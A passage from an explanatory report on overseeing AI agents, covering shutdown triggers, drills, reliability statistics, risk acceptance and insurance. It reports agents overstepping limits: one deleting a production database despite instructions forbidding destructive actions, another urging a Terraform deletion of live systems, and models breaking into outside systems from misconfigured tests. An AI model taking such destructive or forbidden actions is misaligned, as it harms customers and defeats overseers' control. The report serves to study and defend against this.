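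Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete databases. Railway's system required no confirmation before deleting the volume, which held both the live data and the backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so detection was quick, but it made no difference to the deletion because the agent had needed only one call to Railway and there was no second harmful action to prevent. In this case the formula's rate and stop time don't matter, and the loss is the damage from that one action. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive actions without permission, but they didn't stop it. Afterwards it listed the rules it had broken, though a model's explanation of its own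 behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted.

Only measures already in place could have helped. Crane complains that Railway's keys couldn't be restricted to particular operations or environments. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the process for creating a key didn't make that choice obvious. Both agree that this key gave far more access than the work required.

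Railway later recovered all the data. Its website had already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but requests sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway now applies the delay to both. A deletion is therefore a queued action, and no data is lost if someone cancels it in time. How quickly the company can stop a deletion matters again, because it has two days to do so instead of nine seconds.

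A person can also watch the harmful action happen without recognising it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by a developer who writes as alexeyondata, describes the loss of an online course platform with two and a half years of students' work on 26 February 2026. The agent, Claude Code, was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. The developer had changed computers and left that file behind, so the agent started duplicating existing systems. The developer noticed the long list of systems being created and cancelled the job, but some duplicates were already in place.

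That stop worked reasonably well, but during the clean-up the agent loaded the old file, which listed the live systems, and said that deleting everything through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". The developer thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead, discovering the mistake only when the course website was down. The command had also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that the developer couldn't see, and restoring it took about 24 hours.

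The developer has since stored backups where Terraform can't delete them, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. Every night, a program also restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data. A company that relies on backups to limit its loss should test them in a similar way, because an untested backup may turn out to be missing or unusable.

Few public accounts are this precise about times. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In The Standard's summary of the same report, an AI agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputes this, calling the interruption brief without giving a duration and blaming an access role that someone had misconfigured. It has since required a second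 person to review access to live systems, which is sensible whichever account is correct.

### Letting software order the stop

An automatic trigger stops an agent, or some of its actions, without waiting for a person. It can shorten the time needed to detect a problem and remove the need for a person to decide whether to stop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring that compares an agent's behaviour with rules or a normal baseline, and raises an alert or pauses the agent if the behaviour is unusual. They also recommend automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, but don't say how fast any of this should happen. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary of the case by the law firm WilmerHale, includes in its lessons for other brokers controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

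Some simple triggers could have the payment system hold all refunds if the agent pays twice on one order, or if payments in any ten minutes exceed a set amount. These rules catch a runaway agent quickly but would miss the European fault, in which each payment looks ordinary.

To catch that fault, the retailer could have a separate program re-decide every fifth refund, or four a minute. After each batch of 20 checks, which takes five minutes, the trigger holds all payments if the program disagrees with too many of the agent's decisions. Suppose the program disagrees with 1% of refunds on a normal day and 10% during the fault. The retailer then has to choose how many disagreements are too many:

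| Disagreements that trip the trigger | Average time to trip | Wrong refunds paid by then | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 20 | 8 minutes | €1,300 | Five a day |
| 3 in 20 | 15 minutes | €2,500 | Two a week |
| 4 in 20 | 38 minutes | €6,000 | One every twelve weeks |

These averages are rough and assume that the agent works around the clock and that the checks and the hold take almost no time. With a threshold of three, the retailer would lose about €2,500 instead of €12,000. The checking program needs to make different mistakes from the agent, so it could miss the agent's errors if it runs on the same model with the same instructions.

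### The price of false alarms

A lower threshold catches the fault sooner, but at some point the false alarms do more harm than the faults. The harm from each false alarm depends on what the trigger does. The software vendor Robylon estimates that an unnecessary pause in customer support leaves people with a few hundred emails to handle over an hour. It gives no data, and the disruption would be greater at a desk that pays 1,200 refunds an hour. Instead of shutting the desk down, the trigger could hold payments for ten minutes while a clerk looks at the three suspect refunds and decides whether to release the rest.

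If a hold like that costs €20 in staff time, lowering the threshold from four disagreements to three adds about 100 false alarms a year, at a cost of €2,000, and saves about €3,500 each time a real fault occurs. That is worthwhile if the retailer expects at least one such fault every 21 months or so. Lowering it again, to two, adds almost 1,700 false alarms a year, at a cost of €33,000, and saves only another €1,200 per fault. The retailer would have to expect nearly 30 faults a year to justify that.

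False alarms may do more harm by weakening the control than by taking up staff time. A clerk who gets five a day will soon release the payments without looking, and an engineer may quietly switch the trigger off. The trigger would then still be on the list of controls but do almost nothing.

Where false alarms make a fully automatic stop too expensive, the company can adopt OpenAI's rule of pausing unless someone dismisses the alert in time, with a deadline much shorter than 30 minutes. If the system held all payments unless the European engineer dismissed the alert within five minutes, the decision would take at most five minutes. Cutting it from 20 minutes to five would save €2,400.

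Triggers can also do harm. A fraudster who learns what sets one off could submit strange claims to close the refund desk on its busiest day. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do damage, so a trigger should put the agent into its predefined safe state.

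## Testing the shutdown procedure

The refund agent has a written shutdown procedure, but nobody has tried it yet. Few companies seem to be further along. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern IT, put questions about AI to more than 3,400 of them for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) includes these results:

| Subject | Answers |
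|---|---|
| How fast the organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident | Don't know 56%, within 60 minutes 32%, longer 7% |
| Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or a serious error | Board or executives 28%, chief information or technology officer 18%, chief information security officer 13%, don't know 20% |
| How people oversee what AI systems do | Approve most actions beforehand 36%, review some afterwards 26%, step in only when alerted 11%, don't know 20% |
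| Whether the organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident | High confidence 43%, low or no confidence 27% |

The full results followed in May. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026), 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. The share with any such process was 20%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk*. Another 39% didn't know whether their organisation had one, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

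These figures have several weaknesses. The respondents all work in ISACA's field, and an auditor may not know whether the engineer who runs an agent could stop it within a minute. The question about halting covers all AI systems, from writing assistants to agents that make payments. ISACA also sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

Some people who don't know how long a shutdown would take may work for companies that could stop a system quickly. Among 681 European respondents, 59% didn't know the stop time and 21% said they could halt a system within half an hour. ISACA (2026) took this to suggest that at most organisations a compromised system could run unchecked for more than half an hour, but that doesn't follow from these figures.

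The confident answers are not much better as evidence. Only 12% of respondents reported regular testing, but 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour, so at least 20% gave that answer without a regularly tested process. The poll is most useful as a measure of what boards can find out, because directors would ask auditors and security staff about stop times, and more than half of those polled couldn't have answered.

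### Four kinds of drill

A company can rehearse a shutdown by talking it through, trying it on a copy of the agent, stopping the live agent without warning, or causing a fault on purpose. Each method is more realistic and riskier than the one before.

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an incident and asks staff who would do what. The UK government's *Exercising Good Practice Annexes* notes that this takes relatively little preparation. The exercise puts no refunds at risk, and it can show whether people understand the plan. The retailer might find out that Reid and the on-call engineer each thought the other had the password to the vendor's console. But nobody touches any equipment, so the exercise can't show that the payment key stops working when someone disables it. The danger is that the company counts the exercise as proof that the shutdown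 works.

In a technical test, staff carry out the real shutdown steps on a copy of the agent whose payment tool moves no money. This shows whether the commands work and how long they take, and software can repeat much of it every night. The test can miss anything that exists only in the live system, such as a forgotten second key. The copy may also be less isolated than its builders think. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which misconfigured tests left the company's models connected to the internet and the models broke into real outside systems. Staff should therefore verify a copy's isolation before every test.

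In an unannounced test of the live system, the on-call engineer gets a call and has to stop the agent. The test shows whether the engineer can do it at that hour, with the passwords and permissions they actually have. It also delays real refunds, may leave claims half-finished, and could reveal that the agent won't restart. The engineer should know that such drills happen, but not when. A senior manager has to approve the date, and someone with the authority to call off the drill has to watch it.

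Because the test starts with a call, it skips detection, which took 45 of the 70 minutes in the European example. Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose and waiting to see whether anyone notices, so it can measure the whole stop time, including detection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend chaos testing, a form of fault injection, for agents. The fault could spread and cause real damage, so a company should try this last, after it has shown in easier drills that it can stop the agent.

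NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) recommends a similar order, with training and a discussion exercise before staff practise their duties in a simulation. It also advises testing the systems a company really uses, where feasible, because a test should be as close as possible to normal operating conditions.

### A drill for the refund agent

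The retailer first needs to decide how quickly it must be able to stop the refund agent. Suppose the agent pays out $6,000 in its busiest hour, and the retailer will tolerate losing $3,000 to a single fault. If every refund in that hour were wrong, the loss would reach $3,000 after 30 minutes. The retailer therefore sets a maximum stop time of 30 minutes, with 15 minutes to detect the fault, ten to decide whether to stop the agent and five to stop it.

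The company holds a discussion exercise in December and tries every step of the shutdown procedure on a copy of the agent in early January. The live drill takes place on 12 January 2027, three days before the deadline in the registry. Helen Marsh, the chief operating officer, has approved the date. Priya Nair, who reviews the agent's risks but doesn't run the agent, directs the drill.

Nair has invented a group of customers and given the agent last year's 60-day returns policy for them only. Starting at 2:00 a.m., these customers claim refunds on day 45, one every two minutes. The payment system records the refunds but moves no money. Dana Ortiz, the owner, and Sam Reid, the operator, have agreed not to answer their phones. Nair has also scheduled a job that will restart the agent at 3:00 a.m. unless someone finds and disables the job.

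| Stage | The retailer passes if |
|---|---|
| Detection | An alert reaches the on-call engineer within 15 minutes of the first wrong refund |
| Decision | The engineer orders a stop within ten minutes of the alert, without waiting for Ortiz or Reid |
| Execution | Within five minutes of the order, the payment system refuses all requests from AG-0117 and holds its queued refunds |
| Staying stopped | The 3:00 a.m. job doesn't restart the agent, and no delivery checker is still running |
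| Safe state | By 8:00 a.m., the clerks have a list marking every open claim as paid, unpaid or uncertain |
| Manual work | By noon, the clerks and the fixed-rule program have decided every claim that arrived before 9:00 a.m. |
| Recovery | Tom Becker, Ortiz's deputy, approves the restart in writing; the agent then refuses a new day-45 claim, and no customer's refund is lost or paid twice |

Nair ends the drill at once if a real incident begins. Grance and colleagues set the same rule for the director of an exercise. She also ends it if money moves for an invented customer, or if the agent is still making payments after an hour. If the vendor won't take part, a colleague can play its emergency desk, but the drill then doesn't test how quickly the vendor responds.

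Suppose the alert arrives after 11 minutes, the engineer spends 14 minutes trying to reach Ortiz, and the key stops working three minutes after the order. The 28-minute total is within the limit, but the retailer has still failed the drill, because the same hesitation would have pushed the stop past half an hour if detection had taken its full 15 minutes. A better fix than blaming the engineer is to start every alert with Marsh's written permission to stop the agent, since blame would teach the next engineer to hide delays.

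### What a run of successes proves

If the retailer passes its next four drills, Marsh may conclude that the shutdown is reliable. Four passes are much weaker evidence than they seem. If the shutdown has a probability p of failing each time, the chance of passing n drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with n passes is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

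(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Passes in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | One month |
| 4 | 53% | Four months |
| 12 | 22% | One year |
| 59 | Just under 5% | Almost five years |
| 299 | Just under 1% | Almost 25 years |

A shutdown procedure that fails 53% of the time would still pass four drills in a row about once in 20 tries, so 53% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after four passes. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps even zero, but four passes can't show that. After a long run of passes, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same bound, a shortcut that *A Look at the Rule of Three* examines. For four drills it gives 75%, which is much too high.

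Drills are much better at finding serious defects than at proving reliability. Four drills have a 94% chance of revealing the problem if a shutdown fails half the time, but only a 19% chance if it fails 5% of the time. If the retailer changes the procedure after a failed drill, it should restart its count of passed drills, because the earlier passes were for a different procedure.

The bound also depends on assumptions that real drills rarely meet. Every drill must either pass or fail, the results must be independent, and the probability of failure must stay the same, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. Software engineers add that the tests should resemble the demands the system will face in use, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Four drills on Tuesday mornings with the same engineer provide an amount of evidence closer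 to that of one independent drill than of four. A new version of the vendor's platform could also change the failure rate.

The retailer should vary the hour, the engineer, the absent managers, the kind of fault and the unavailable systems between drills, because repeating one scenario can miss a common cause of failure. Suppose the vendor's console is down in one real incident out of five, and the shutdown always fails when that happens. The failure rate is then at least 20%, but the retailer could pass 59 drills with the console working and never discover the problem. Varying the scenarios means repeating each one less often, which is usually a good trade for a company that can run only a handful of live drills.

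### How nuclear engineers test a shutdown

Nuclear power stations have automatic protection systems that shut down the reactor when something goes wrong. For Sizewell B, a British station, assessors used a target of no more than one failure per 10,000 occasions when the system has to act. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 failure-free tests for 99% confidence in that target. The formula above, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, gives about 46,000.

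Engineers can test a reactor's shutdown software by sending it large numbers of randomly generated demands in a simulated environment, since nobody could shut down a working reactor that often. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing of this kind.

The retailer can do the same with the automatic parts of its shutdown, but it can't wake an engineer 46,000 times. Instead, it can test the parts separately. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes a method for calculating a cautious bound on a whole system's reliability from independent tests of its components.

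A simple version works for the refund agent. Suppose that in a year the retailer does the following, without a single failure:

- On 300 nights, software disables the payment key on a copy of the system.
- On the same 300 nights, software holds the payment queue on the copy.
- Sixty times, at random hours, the on-call engineer gets a realistic alert and has ten minutes to make the right decision. The agent keeps running.

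If the shutdown needs all three parts to work, its failure rate can't exceed the sum of theirs. To be 95% confident in all three bounds at once, the retailer has to raise each slightly above its value in the table, to 1.4% for the key, 1.4% for the queue and 6.6% for the engineer. Together they limit the shutdown's failure rate to about 9%. Full drills would need 31 successes in a row to give the same limit, and 12 would only bring it down to 22%.

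The 9% assumes that the copy behaves like the live system, and it covers only these three parts, not the connections between them. For example, the engineer might make the right decision but then disable a key that the agent stopped using last month. Only a full drill would catch that, so the retailer still needs a few every year.

Reactor protection also has an advantage over the refund desk because its software responds to measurements such as temperature and pressure, and engineers can specify in advance which readings should cause a shutdown. The retailer has to recognise that an ordinary-looking refund is wrong, so even thousands of successful tests of the payment key would not show that anyone will notice the next fault.

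### When to repeat a drill

US federal agencies must test or exercise their plans for IT disruptions and security incidents at least once a year, according to Grance and colleagues, who also recommend an exercise after organisational changes or updates to a plan. For an agent that makes payments, a year between tests is probably too long.

Suppose some change breaks the shutdown about once every two years without anyone noticing. A developer might issue a new key, or an administrator might remove the engineer's access. With yearly drills, each break lasts six months on average before a drill reveals it, so the shutdown is broken about a quarter of the time. With quarterly drills, that falls to about 6%. These figures assume that every drill would reveal the break, which is another reason to drill on the live system.

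The retailer should also repeat a drill when something changes that the shutdown depends on:

- The agent gets a new tool, payment route or type of sub-agent.
- The vendor changes its platform or its stop command.
- People join or leave the stop list.
- A drill or a real stop has failed, and staff have fixed the cause.

Some changes need only part of the full drill. When a new engineer joins the rota, one practice alert and one stop on the copy may be enough. A new payment route needs a test on the live system, because the existing stop may not cover it. After a change to the underlying model, the retailer should repeat the fault injection to check that its monitoring still catches the agent's mistakes.

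A real shutdown can replace a scheduled drill if the retailer measured it just as carefully. Shutdowns triggered by false alarms should count too, because they test every step after detection.

### Evidence and independent checks

Grance and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for judging an exercise beforehand and assigning some staff solely to record what happens. Participants discuss the exercise immediately afterwards, while they still remember the details. A written report then covers the scope, scenario, observations, recommendations and participants.

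For the refund agent, the retailer should also keep:

- a dated copy of the pass criteria from before the drill;
- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and shutdown procedure;
- the payment system's own record of every request from AG-0117, including those it refused;
- the times of the first wrong refund, the alert, the order to stop and the last accepted request;
- each failure, with the name of the person fixing it and the date of the repeat test;
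- Becker's written approval of the restart.

The payment records matter most because neither the agent nor the team that runs it produces them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. If the agent's status page shows a stop at 2:28 but the payment system accepted a request from the agent at 2:31, the agent stopped no earlier than 2:31.

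Internal audit needs to do more than read these documents, because a shutdown procedure can look good on paper and still fail. *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes an AI assistant that passes a security review with the right vendor certificates and a round of test questions. Weeks later, an employee gets it to reveal all its hidden instructions in a casual conversation.

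The auditors can recalculate the stop time from the raw payment records, counting from the first wrong refund rather than from the alert. They can check that nobody relaxed the pass criteria after the drill, and repeat a few of the steps that staff say they have fixed. They should also ask for a list of every drill started, including abandoned ones. If a shutdown fails half the time, a team that runs four drills has a 94% chance of at least one pass, and it may report only a passing drill to the board.

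About once a year, the auditors should pick an agent from the registry and choose the date of an unannounced drill. Marsh would still approve the safety limits, but the team that runs the agent would have no chance to prepare. If that drill takes much longer than the team's own, the board should rely on the time from the auditors' drill.

The vendor's part is the hardest to check because the retailer's payment records can't show whether the delivery checkers on the vendor's computers have stopped. The auditors need the vendor's logs and a contractual right to see them.

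## Who accepts the risk that remains

After a drill, the retailer knows more about how well it can stop the agent, but someone still has to decide whether to keep running it. The stakes are highest at the European refund desk, where the agent pays 20 refunds a minute. Suppose the board has set a tolerance of €50,000 a year for wrong refunds there.

### Estimating what is left

The estimate starts with the inherent risk. Suppose the retailer expects three faults a year like the one that cost it €160 a minute. With no alerts, limits or shutdown procedure, each might run for a 48-hour weekend, until the accounts team came in and compared the refunds with the returned goods. That would cost €460,800 per fault and €1,382,400 a year. The figure is rough, but Helen Marsh, the chief operating officer, can use it to see how much the retailer relies on its controls.

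The retailer then lowers the estimate only for controls that have passed a realistic test. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, which sets out the procedure for US federal agencies, has assessors determine whether each control works as intended and produces the desired outcome. Documents alone aren't enough to determine this because, as Sure points out, logs can prove what an agent did without proving that a control worked.

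Some controls deserve only partial credit. Khoo and colleagues warn that a filter for hidden instructions may miss new kinds of attack if its developers trained it on old ones. They also warn of risks from combined capabilities, which a company can overlook if it tests each capability separately. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records. The shutdown procedure gets no credit until staff have passed a drill.

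Once drills have shown that staff can stop the European agent in 70 minutes, each fault they catch costs €12,000, the loss worked out earlier for a stop of that length. Three faults cost €36,000, which is within tolerance. But this assumes that someone always notices. If 2% of faults run unnoticed for a whole weekend, the average cost of a fault is:

0.98 × €12,000 + 0.02 × €460,800 = €20,976

Three faults a year then cost €62,928 on average, which is above tolerance. The weekend case would happen only about once in 17 years, but it accounts for more than 40% of the total.

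### Avoiding, reducing, transferring or accepting

The retailer could avoid the risk by having clerks handle European refunds again, buy insurance, or ask the board to raise the tolerance. Reducing the risk with a payout cap is probably cheapest.

Suppose the payment system lets the agent pay out €400,000 in total, then holds all further refunds until a clerk checks the latest 30 and resets the counter. With refunds averaging €80, the agent reaches the cap in about 250 minutes. If a fault makes 10% of refunds wrong and starts just after a reset, it will have cost €40,000 by the time the agent reaches the cap. A clerk who checks 30 refunds then has a 96% chance of finding at least one that is wrong. If no clerk is on duty at that point, further refunds are delayed until one is.

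| Assumption | Average cost of a fault | Average loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| No controls, so every fault runs for 48 hours | €460,800 | €1,382,400 |
| Staff stop every fault in 70 minutes | €12,000 | €36,000 |
| 2% of faults run for 48 hours | €20,976 | €62,928 |
| 2% of faults run until they reach the cap | €12,560 | €37,680 |

The checks take about an hour and a half a day. At €25 an hour, that is roughly €13,000 a year, about half of what the cap saves in expected losses. The retailer can't count the saving until someone has tested the cap. NIST has assessors retest a control after a repair and leave the original results unchanged, so the official who decides can see both sets of results.

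A single year's cost can differ greatly from the average. With exactly three faults a year, 94% of years cost €36,000. The other 6% cost at least €484,800 without the cap and at least €64,000 with it. The board therefore has to specify whether €50,000 is a long-run average or a limit for any single year. With the cap, the retailer can keep the long-run average within €50,000, but it can't promise to stay within that amount every year.

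### The acceptance record

A record for the European desk might look like this. The names and test results are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | AG-0117 at the European refund desk, with the model, instructions, tools and limits in use on 25 January 2027 |
| Risk | The agent pays refunds it should refuse, and nobody notices in time |
| Inherent risk | About €1.4 million a year |
| Controls credited, with evidence | Alerts: caught all 20 faults planted at random hours. Shutdown: 68 minutes in a live drill. Payout cap: held in 300 tests on a copy and one live test |
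| Controls given no credit | Filter for hidden instructions, which has faced only known attacks; the vendor's promise to help within the hour, which nobody has tested |
| Residual risk | About €38,000 a year on average, or €48,000 on a cautious reading of the alert tests; about €40,000 in the worst single case |
| Tolerance | €50,000 a year on average |
| Outside the figures | One customer's address reaching another; new kinds of fraud; lost trust |
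| Decision | Accept, 29 January 2027 |
| Signed by | Helen Marsh, chief operating officer, for financial loss; Laura Stein, general counsel, for customer data |
| Evidence checked by | Priya Nair, operational risk |
| Conditions | A clerk checks 30 refunds before each reset of the cap; an engineer is on call at all hours; the limit per claim stays at €100 |
| Expires | 31 July 2027, after which the agent may only recommend refunds |
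| Reopens if | A fourth fault occurs within 12 months; one fault costs more than €40,000; an alert test or drill fails; the model, a tool or a payment route changes; a signatory leaves |

The scope ties Marsh's acceptance to one particular setup, so a new model from the vendor would need a new decision.

The row for risks outside the figures makes it less likely that a reader will take €38,000 for the whole risk. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that an organisation can answer for a system it only partly understands if, among other things, it keeps the remaining unknowns visible, states its assumptions and updates them as the system changes. The events that reopen the decision prompt the organisation to update its assumptions. One of these events is a fourth fault in a year. At €12,560 each, four faults cost €50,240, which suggests that the residual risk is no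 longer within tolerance.

### Who has the authority to sign

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) calls the person or role that can accept or reject a residual risk a "responsibility anchor". The anchor needs formal authority over the system or one area of responsibility, such as security. Technical access, such as the ability to deploy the agent, is not enough.

Wang and Liu would find a company's real anchors by comparing its written rules, technical permissions and what people actually do. At the retailer, the rules might name Marsh while engineers routinely launch agents without asking her. Until the retailer resolves that conflict, Wang and Liu would say it has no valid way to accept the risk. They haven't yet tested their framework in real organisations, but an auditor could make this comparison in a few days.

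The retailer might tie the anchor's seniority to these levels of loss:

| Average loss a year | Largest plausible single loss | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €5,000 | Up to €10,000 | The manager above the agent's owner |
| Up to €50,000 | Up to €100,000 | The chief operating officer |
| Up to €200,000 | Up to €1 million | The chief executive, who informs the board |
| More than €200,000 | More than €1 million | The board |

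If the two columns point to different people, the more senior one decides. Otherwise a manager who saw only a small average loss might accept the risk of a ruinous one. Any risk above tolerance also goes to the board, because it set the tolerance. The payout cap brings the European desk's risk within Marsh's authority; without the cap, only the board could accept it.

Marsh shouldn't be able to delegate the decision to someone more junior. Under NIST's procedure, only the authorizing official can accept risk, and that official can't delegate the decision. Microsoft is less strict about the AI models it develops. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its policy, under which executive officers "or their delegates" make the final decision on deployment. Delegation is convenient when executives are busy, but a board may later find that the person who signed had little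 power to refuse. The retailer can cover absences by naming a deputy of similar rank in advance.

Some decisions need more than one signature. Marsh can accept the loss of the company's money, but Stein has her own right to refuse a risk to customers' data. For such cases, Wang and Liu require every anchor to accept:

accepted = Marsh accepts AND Stein accepts

If Marsh has signed and Stein hasn't, the decision is "acceptance pending" and the agent can't go live. If the general counsel's post is vacant, nobody has the authority to give the missing signature, so the retailer has to appoint someone before it can decide.

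Neither the person who built the agent nor its owner should sign off on the remaining risk, because both want the agent to launch. Wang and Liu allow one person to build software and accept its risk, as must happen in a one-person company. A company with a chief operating officer doesn't need to give both jobs to the same person.

The provider can't sign off on the remaining risk because it doesn't know the retailer's risk tolerance and doesn't bear most of the loss. It can supply test results, which the retailer's reviewer should check. Microsoft's executives decide whether to release a model, but the retailer still has to decide whether to let the model pay refunds.

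A person has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, though an agent can gather the evidence and fill in the form. A manager who signs the acceptance can be questioned and disciplined, and may have legal duties. Agents can already approve one another's work, but according to Dykstra, an agent's approval "attaches responsibility to no one" unless the surrounding system assigns it to somebody.

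### Why agents cannot be accepted one at a time

Suppose the retailer eventually has 50 agents, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. It should expect one serious failure a year on average, whatever the cause. But how much those failures cluster together depends heavily on whether the agents fail independently.

| | Independent failures | One shared model that fails |
|---|---|---|
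| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with none | 36% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more in a year | Less than one in ten million | 2% |
| Chance that all 50 fail in a year | Practically none | 2% |

If its 50 agents shared a model, the retailer would probably go many years without a failure and conclude that the agents were safe, but all 50 could then fail in the same week.

Real agents fall between these extremes, but even a small shared cause greatly raises the chance that many fail together. If a quarter of each agent's 2% risk comes from the shared model, the chance that all 50 fail together is 0.5% a year. That is about 100,000 times the chance that ten or more would fail in a year if their failures were independent.

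Models are only one thing that agents share. Fifty acceptance records may all rely on the same on-call engineer to order a stop within ten minutes, and on the same clerks to take over the work. Each record can be reasonable on its own, but the engineer can't investigate 50 agents at once. Wang and Liu note that units which work separately may also share tools and sources of information. To account for this, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes propagation as a separate factor in its formula for expected harm:

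expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × authority × propagation

If a cap limits each of the 50 agents to a loss of €40,000, their combined loss averages €40,000 a year with or without the shared model. With the shared model, however, there is a 2% chance each year of losing €2 million at once. Marsh could sign all 50 records without exceeding her authority, although under the retailer's own approval levels only the board may accept a possible loss of €2 million.

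The registry should therefore list each agent's model, platform and fallback staff, and someone should add up the possible losses for each shared dependency. The board can then limit the total. A limit of €1 million per model would allow 25 agents capped at €40,000 each. The retailer could run the other 25 on a second model, which would roughly double the chance of a bad year but halve the loss in such a year. It would also have to test two models, and both might still depend on the same cloud company.

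### What insurance and contracts cover

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay the retailer's losses above the first €25,000 of each fault. Without the payout cap, the insurer would pay €435,800 after a weekend fault, or about €26,000 a year on average. It has to charge more than that average to cover its own costs, so the retailer's average yearly cost, including the premium, would rise above €62,928. Insurance can make sense if a single loss of €460,800 would threaten the business, but unlike the payout cap, it doesn't bring the average within tolerance.

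The retailer may also have trouble finding such a policy. General liability insurance pays for harm to other people, but a wrong refund costs the retailer its own money. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from a Washington think tank, notes that covering the loss of financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most companies don't have. Even a crime policy may not pay if the agent made a mistake and no crime was involved.

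Insurance cover for harm to others is becoming less certain. Until recently, ordinary policies often covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 ISO, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) lists three in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from products and completed work.

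All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons expects disputes over how far they reach. If an employee sends a defamatory email that an agent drafted, an insurer and its customer could reasonably disagree about whether the harm arose out of AI.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, which also cites a press report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. W.R. Berkley's wording is especially broad and covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Berkley designed it for policies that include directors' and officers' liability, so directors have a personal interest in it. In July, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

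Cyber insurers have been slower to exclude AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most were clarifying how their existing wording applies. But cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, and the refund agent would be using access that the retailer gave it. If an agent makes a costly decision while working as designed, some insurers may treat that as a non-cyber event, so the European fault could easily fall outside the policy.

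The market for dedicated AI insurance is small but growing. Cowbell announced a standalone policy in November for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). CSIS reports limits of up to $25 million per customer at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Those limits are low for a global bank but far above anything the refund desk could lose, so the price and the exclusions matter more to the retailer.

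Insurers have the same difficulty with shared failures as the retailer's board. They can cover one company's losses, but a fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. They also can't easily tell whether a customer's controls work, so a retailer that shows them its drill results may get better terms, although AI insurance is too new for anyone to be sure.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but the law firm Fenwick also warns of "gap risk", where each policy narrows its AI cover separately and no single policy covers the whole loss. A revised definition may also narrow cover without an obvious exclusion. For instance, a policy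 that defines "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what an agent does. Before each renewal, the retailer could describe a few specific events to its broker, such as a weekend of wrong refunds or a leaked address, and ask it to state in writing which policy would pay.

Contracts with vendors usually transfer even less. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. CSIS cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that such limits are typical and that vendors give no performance warranties. If the retailer pays its vendor €60,000 a year on similar terms, it could recover at most €60,000 of a €460,800 loss. It might recover nothing if the vendor promised no level of accuracy. Large providers often cover customers against intellectual property claims, but that doesn't cover wrong refunds.

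The acceptance record should therefore count money from an insurer or vendor only if the wording clearly covers the event.

### Are the figures false precision?

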